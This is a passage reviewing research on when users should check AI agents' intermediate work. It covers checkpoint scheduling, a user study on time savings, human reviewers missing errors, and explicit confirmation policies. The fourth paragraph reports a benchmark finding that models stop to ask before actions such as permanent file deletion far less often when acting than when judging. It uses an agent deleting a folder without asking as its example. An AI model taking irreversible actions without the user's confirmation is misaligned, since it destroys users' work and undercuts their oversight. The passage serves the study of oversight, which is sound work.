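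*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of requests as a way to save time. If an agent takes 12 steps and gets each one right 91% of the time, it will get all 12 right in only 32% of runs. After a mistake, it has to redo every step that followed. If the user checks only at the end, a lot of work may be wasted, but checking every step is tedious. For each possible next checkpoint, the paper's algorithm adds the time needed to confirm the result to the expected time needed to find and correct any mistake made since the last checkpoint and redo the steps after it. It works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

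One study compared a schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with a final check, a reduction of 13.54%. Thirty-nine people preferred the intermediate checks. These checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but lengthened it slightly when the mistake came late.

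These results concern time and preference. The algorithm is based on the assumption that a person who checks will always recognise an error, but participants in the researchers' own preliminary study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. People also checked steps after they were finished, which is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

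Someone still has to decide which actions those are. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately about which were risky. Leaving the choice to the agent may also be unreliable. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten AI models scenarios such as moving a file to the trash, where the user can recover it, and deleting it permanently. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out the task itself than when it only judged a proposed action. One model's rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. An agent may therefore delete the "export-old" folder without asking, even if it would have judged that it should ask.

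Written rules helped. The three models that Pochampally tested with an explicit policy applied it correctly at least 97% of the time. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows with agents, has fixed rules like this. Its agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter their own permissions. They also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A comparable rule for the coding agent would be to ask before any irreversible deletion, and to move other files it would delete to a folder from which the developer can restore them.
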